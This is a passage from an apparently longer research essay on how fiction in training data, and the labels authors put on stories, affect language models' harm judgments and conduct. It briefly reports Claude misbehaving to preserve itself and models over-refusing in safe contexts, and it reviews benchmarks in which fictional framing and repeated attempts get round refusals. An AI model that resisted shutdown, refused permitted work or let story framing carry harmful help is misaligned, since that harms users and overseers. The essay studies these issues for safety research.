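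Another test in that study is closer to the boyfriend's request, because the user is the one who might do something wrong. Tice and colleagues gave their models a personality questionnaire in which, for example, someone asks whether it is okay to destroy a woman's business as revenge. The possible answers range from talking to her to hacking her systems. Before post-training, the model trained on text about good AIs gave fewer manipulative and callous answers than the ordinary model. Accounts of AIs facing shutdown thus had some influence on advice about human quarrels, but post-training removed most of the differences between the models.

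What a model learns from text about people can also affect how it acts as an assistant. The conversations that nearly ended Claude's misbehaviour when its own survival was at stake were about dilemmas faced by human users. The toxic persona feature shows that a model can use what it has learned from human speech when it answers as an assistant. The *Story Imprinting* experiment bears most directly on fiction, since stories whose characters argued about future generations changed GPT-4.1's own choices between charities.

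So fictional people can influence an assistant. But those stories were concentrated and consistently favored one kind of behavior, while novels vary widely. There may be several characters like the sister who comes to fetch Anna for every one like Daniel. His net influence, if any, would depend on how often stories present such men as reasonable and how much other text contradicts them.

The four-model comparison could settle this if it used stories about controlling partners. Each model would cost about $35,000 to train if it were the same size as those in *Alignment Pretraining*.

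## What fictional requests and judgments of harm in context reveal

Pretraining several models to compare labelled and stripped stories is expensive, but anyone can test a finished assistant in an afternoon. Researchers therefore know much more about how finished models handle cruelty in different settings than about how stripping labels from stories affects training. Their tests include whether models help with harmful requests framed as stories, but the results aren't direct evidence of what models learn from fiction.

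### One sentence in four places

Take a line that Daniel might write: "I've hidden her car keys, so she won't be seeing her sister this weekend."

| Where the line appears | What it does there | A sensible response from an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| In his story | Shows readers what sort of man he is | Help the novelist with the next line |
| In a newspaper report of his trial | Records evidence | Summarise it accurately |
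| In a text message to the sister | Threatens | Help her work out how to keep Anna safe |
| Above a request for better hiding places | Asks for help in controlling someone | Decline and say why |

The response should change across the four settings because they differ in who is speaking, whether he means it and who could get hurt, but the verdict on the act should stay the same. Hiding Anna's keys to keep her from her sister is wrong in all four. New facts could change that verdict, since hiding the keys would be a kindness if Anna were drunk and about to drive. A genre label changes the purpose of the sentence but adds no such fact.

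*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor et al., 2022) separates three kinds of context: the surrounding text, the application in which a model is running, and the society where people read the output. In its example of the first, "They should all be killed" sounds murderous on its own, but the previous sentence shows that "they" are experiments with a bug. An author's note is also surrounding text, so stripping it removes this kind of context.

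It also helps to separate what a text describes from what someone thinks of it. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) does this for Reddit comments by recording the proposition a comment conveys separately from the author's attitude towards it. The paper reports that when people disagreed about a comment, both readings were often defensible. A labelling scheme for fiction also needs to record the character's attitude, because it can differ from the author's. Daniel, for example, approves of hiding the keys, and his author doesn't.

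### Whether context changes what models do

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested judgments of harm in context. It paired each of 450 requests that look harmful with a safe context and an unsafe one, and about 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations. Context had a substantial and statistically significant effect on their judgments. According to the notes published with *CASE-Bench*, one category, requests involving crimes against children, counts as unsafe in every context.

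Seven older models agreed with the human majority on 78% to 89% of the items, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and GPT-4o did worst, behind its smaller version. Sun and colleagues found that commercial models disagreed with people mainly in the safe contexts, where a mismatch generally means the model was too cautious. So these models could mostly use context when it was spelled out. But the items were requests rather than stories, and each context was a formal description, much clearer than a typical author's note.

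More recently, *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured conduct. The researchers put eight pieces of bad advice about money or extreme sports into a model's prompt, then asked it 64 other questions, most of them on unrelated subjects. They presented the same advice, word for word, either as examples of how an assistant had answered or as documents to consult. With the documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. With the examples, the rate was about 30 percentage points higher for financial advice and about 32 points higher for sports advice.

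The researchers then looked for the feature that made the difference. Question-and-answer formatting had almost no effect when a label described the advice as negative examples or other people's cases. Asking the model to continue in the style of the documents raised the rate from 0% to 68%. These results are the clearest evidence that framing can control how much the same harmful text affects a model's behaviour, and a label meaning roughly "don't do this" was enough to contain the effect. But the effect varies greatly between models. Grok 4.1 showed a gap of only 11 points for financial advice, and several other recent models showed none.

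That experiment did not change the model's parameters. A note that works in a prompt can still fail in training data, as disclaimers largely did when Slocum and colleagues put them above plausible falsehoods.

*Bad company corrupts good morals* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used narratives instead of advice. Ten models read accounts of murder, deception and other wrongdoing, then answered standard multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios. After 100 violent first-person narratives, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 49% and Mistral 7B's from 53% to 39%, while that of a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model hardly changed. First-person narratives did more damage than third-person versions of the same events, which suggests that a story told by Daniel might do more damage than the same story told in the third person.

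GPT models became more tolerant of mild misconduct, but Mistral 7B condemned ordinary behaviour, so a fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model has come to approve of wrongdoing. The comparison was with prompts that contained no narrative, so some of the loss may come from having a lot of irrelevant text in the prompt. Testing pleasant stories of equal length would show how much. Adding an author's note to the violent stories would test whether seeing the framing helps a model keep its norms.

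### How automatic labels misread authors

If authors' labels are gone, a developer could have a program write new ones. Such programs often confuse mentioning something harmful with endorsing it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes the risk this poses to people who quote a hateful statement to answer it. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its safety classifier for prompts still sometimes flags educational or conversational questions because of the same confusion.

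Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, designed a classifier for web pages to avoid exactly this mistake. It sorts pages into three classes:

- **Safe** pages have nothing to do with the harms in question.
- **Topical** pages discuss a harm neutrally or critically, as a news report or a suicide-prevention guide does.
- **Toxic** pages promote the harm or help people carry it out.

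Topical pages made up 3.4% to 10.6% of pages in the three web collections the researchers examined, while toxic pages made up 2.1% to 4.1%. A filter that did not distinguish between them could remove more discussion of harm than promotion of it.

The researchers built the classifier, HarmFormer, by having GPT-4o label web pages and training a much smaller model on 253,000 of them. HarmFormer scored an F1 of 0.85 for toxic pages overall and 0.91 for sexual content, but only 0.51 for hate and violence. Judging by GPT-4o's labels, about four in ten of the pages it called toxic in that category weren't, and it missed more than half of the toxic ones. Most of its false alarms were pages that merely reported a hateful or violent incident.

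GPT-4o had trouble with the same pages. It scored 0.67 on hate and violence when its labels were compared with those of two human experts. HarmFormer therefore learned partly from mistaken labels, and its test scores measure agreement with GPT-4o rather than with people.

A novel is harder still, because a court reporter usually says who did what to whom, whereas a novelist may give the reader only Daniel's point of view for 300 pages. The published examples of topical pages include journalism, scholarship, health advice and artistic nudity, but no fiction. HarmFormer also processes only the first 1,024 tokens of a page, which would cover the author's note and the first few hundred words of Daniel's story, but not the locked door.

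*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* suggests that filters often flag text that people would keep. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences from the web and decided whether each should be removed. They would have kept 88.5% of those that a pretraining filter flagged and 91.3% of those that a guard model flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the tools disagreed, so these figures aren't error rates for the web as a whole. The students also agreed with each other only moderately.

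The audit also found that guard models agreed most closely with the crudest of the four filters, a list of sexual words. Three guard models and that word list flagged sentences mentioning transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences mentioning cisgender people. A filter with this bias could remove a story because it has transgender characters, regardless of what the author says about the events.

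More context doesn't always improve a program's judgment. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models' labels with people's labels on 1.25 million comments under news articles. Among comments that people considered harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that addressed someone four or more times. Individual human raters flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Replies deep in a thread address people more often, so Haiku's labels made conversations appear to grow more toxic as they went on, while the human labels showed a slight decline in toxicity.

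Yue then showed Haiku the comment that each reply answered, and Haiku's false trend got steeper, from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level of reply. Showing the earlier comment also strengthened the pattern of toxic comments attracting toxic replies in people's judgments, but weakened it in the judgments of all seven models.

Content warnings often address the reader directly ("you may want to skip chapter three"), so a labeller with this habit might score a story as more toxic because it carries a warning. Nobody has tested that on fiction. More generally, Yue's mathematical analysis shows that errors that occur equally often everywhere only weaken a pattern in the labels, but errors that follow the structure of the text can create or reverse one. If a labeller passed stories narrated by abusers because the narrators sound reasonable, and flagged stories that condemn abusers, a model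 could learn that rule. The labeller might still agree with people on most of the archive, because most stories don't involve abuse.

Tone can also make harm difficult to judge. Wiegmann and colleagues include a fan-fiction passage in which a cadaver has gone missing and a young man dismisses it as a coincidence. All three readers agreed that it needed no warning about death, but a program that searches for mentions of corpses would probably give it one. Length adds to the difficulty. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found that models get worse at picking out harmful sentences as a text grows longer and more mixed, though it didn't use continuous narratives, in which the harm may not be in any single sentence.

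A wrong label is arguably worse than a missing one. Replacing the note with the label "toxic" would misrepresent Daniel's author as promoting what she condemns, and replacing it with "safe" would suggest there was nothing to condemn.

### Harmful requests in fictional form

Assistants sometimes help with a harmful request inside a fictional scenario after refusing the same request in plain words. It is hard to say how often this happens. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on 50 harmful requests, using several methods of getting round refusals, one of which relies on fiction. They judged success in three ways. The percentages below combine all three models.

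| How the researchers judged success | Plain requests | Fictional scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The response contains no stock refusal phrase | 12.7% | 66.0% |
| A classifier trained on human preferences rates it as risky | 1.3% | 0% |
| A language model finds it specific, convincing and not a refusal | 8.0% | 37.3% |

Fiction therefore increased compliance about fivefold or had no effect, depending on the judge. Each judge has an obvious weakness. Checking for refusal phrases counts a rambling, useless story as a success. The classifier may miss harmful information in narrative form. The language model gives higher scores for detail and conviction, which good fiction has whether or not anyone could use it to hurt someone. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for these responses, so they couldn't tell which judge was most accurate.

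The problem extends beyond fiction. Another of their methods succeeded 96.0% of the time by the first standard but 2.7% by the third. For one model, 31 of the 50 responses only restated the request.

The number of attempts also matters. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, someone who asks 90 times has about a 60% chance of getting one. When the researchers put each plain request to Llama 2 100 times, the rate by the third standard rose from 0% to 50%. A study that allows more attempts with fiction than without it would exaggerate the effect of the fiction. The same questions about judges and attempts apply to the attack success rates for SafeLM.

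Some of this compliance is also appropriate. If a novelist asks for Daniel's next chapter, the assistant should write one in which he behaves badly. The assistant fails when its response would help a real man control a real woman, even if the response uses a character's name. A useful measure would score these two kinds of compliance separately, and none of the three standards does.

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, studied a related situation, in which a user asks for a harmless task involving harmful material. They combined 1,357 harmful texts with nine ordinary tasks and gave every combination to nine models. An automatic moderation tool judged the responses. On average, 51% of the texts led to a harmful response when the task was translation, compared with 40% for summaries, 33% for writing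 a story and 7% for writing posts on the same topic.

Story writing ranked in the middle of the tasks for how often harmful content got through, which suggests that fiction itself does not relax a model's norms. The rate depended mostly on how much of the supplied text the task required the model to reuse. It also varied with the kind of harm, with graphic violence getting through far more often than hate.

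Chu and colleagues count every one of these responses as a failure, on the principle that a conscientious translator would stop. That principle is debatable, since courts sometimes need threats translated. The moderation tool also rated only the text of each response, with no information about who wanted it or why. The study holds the content fixed and varies the task, but its standard of harm leaves out much of the context that would make the same translation right or wrong.

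### Why compliance says little about stripping

There are at least three explanations for a model's greater willingness to help when a request looks like fiction.

One possible reason a model complies with a harmful request framed as fiction is that it learned separate norms for fiction in pretraining. Characters explain their crimes in thrillers but not on advice pages, so the model would expect such explanations once it recognises a thriller. Of the possible reasons, this is the one that would connect the compliance to the labels on stories.

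A gap in post-training could produce the same behaviour. If developers trained a model mostly to refuse plain harmful requests, it may never have learned to refuse less typical ones. Chu and colleagues favour this explanation of their results, since safety training concentrates on harmful tasks and known tricks rather than on the material that users supply. One of their follow-up tests supports it, because telling models to check the material for safety before translating it substantially reduced harmful responses. The models could therefore often recognise the problem when prompted to look, though the test used only hateful texts, in which the harm was plain.

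The third possibility is that the model can't tell what the user wants. A novelist and someone in Daniel's position might ask for the same scene in the same words. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that two open models refused less reliably when they had to infer a harmful aim than when the request stated it, and the difference grew in longer prompts. This happened without any fiction, which suggests that stories may weaken refusals partly by making the aim less obvious.

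These explanations can all be true, and separating them would take different experiments. Better post-training on fictional requests should close a training gap but would leave real ambiguity about users' aims. If models learn separate norms for fiction, those norms should be visible in the base model's predictions, before any safety training. The differences between finished models suggest that post-training matters a great deal. Chu and colleagues found average harmful response rates of 4% for Llama 3 and 44% for Qwen3, and it seems unlikely that the fiction in the two models' training data differed that much.

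Even if the first explanation were correct, compliance with fictional requests couldn't show what stripping does. None of these studies compared models trained on labelled and unlabelled stories. Both kinds of model would probably treat fictional requests differently from other requests, because one would have learned what happens in dark fiction from the labels and the other from the stories' style and plots. Different treatment of fiction is therefore almost no evidence of which training a model had. A claim about default conduct also has to be tested outside fiction, as in the case of the boyfriend who wants his girlfriend to stay home.

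Clear labels could make this problem worse. In the quarrel example, a model trained with perfect labels puts the chance of violence at 2% when the prompt has no label and 60% when it has one. A model trained on stripped stories puts it at 7.8% without a label and, if it treats a typed label like wording typical of dark fiction, 19.4% with one. So if more than one in eight quarrel prompts carried the label, the model trained with labels would predict more violence overall.

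Much of that would be legitimate fiction, but a better-defined fictional context also gives people a more dependable way to ask for something they intend to use. The return of inoculated traits under related prompts suggests the same risk, as does the jump from 0% to 68% when Liu and colleagues asked a model to continue in the style of harmful documents. But in their experiment, labelling the material as negative examples kept its influence close to zero. Telling a model not to take an abuser's side may therefore have a different effect from asking it to continue a story about abuse.

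Developers can partly control this by marking fiction with a special token that users can't type, so that only developers can switch the fictional context on. AO3's tags and notes are written in ordinary words, which anyone can copy into a prompt.

Researchers could test whether labels only confine such behaviour to fiction or also strengthen it there. They could train one model with accurate labels and another without labels, then give both the same harmful requests in plain and fictional form. If labels only confine the behaviour, the model trained with them should give less usable help with plain requests and no more with fictional ones. If labels also strengthen it, that model should give more usable help inside stories, even after both models receive the same post-training.
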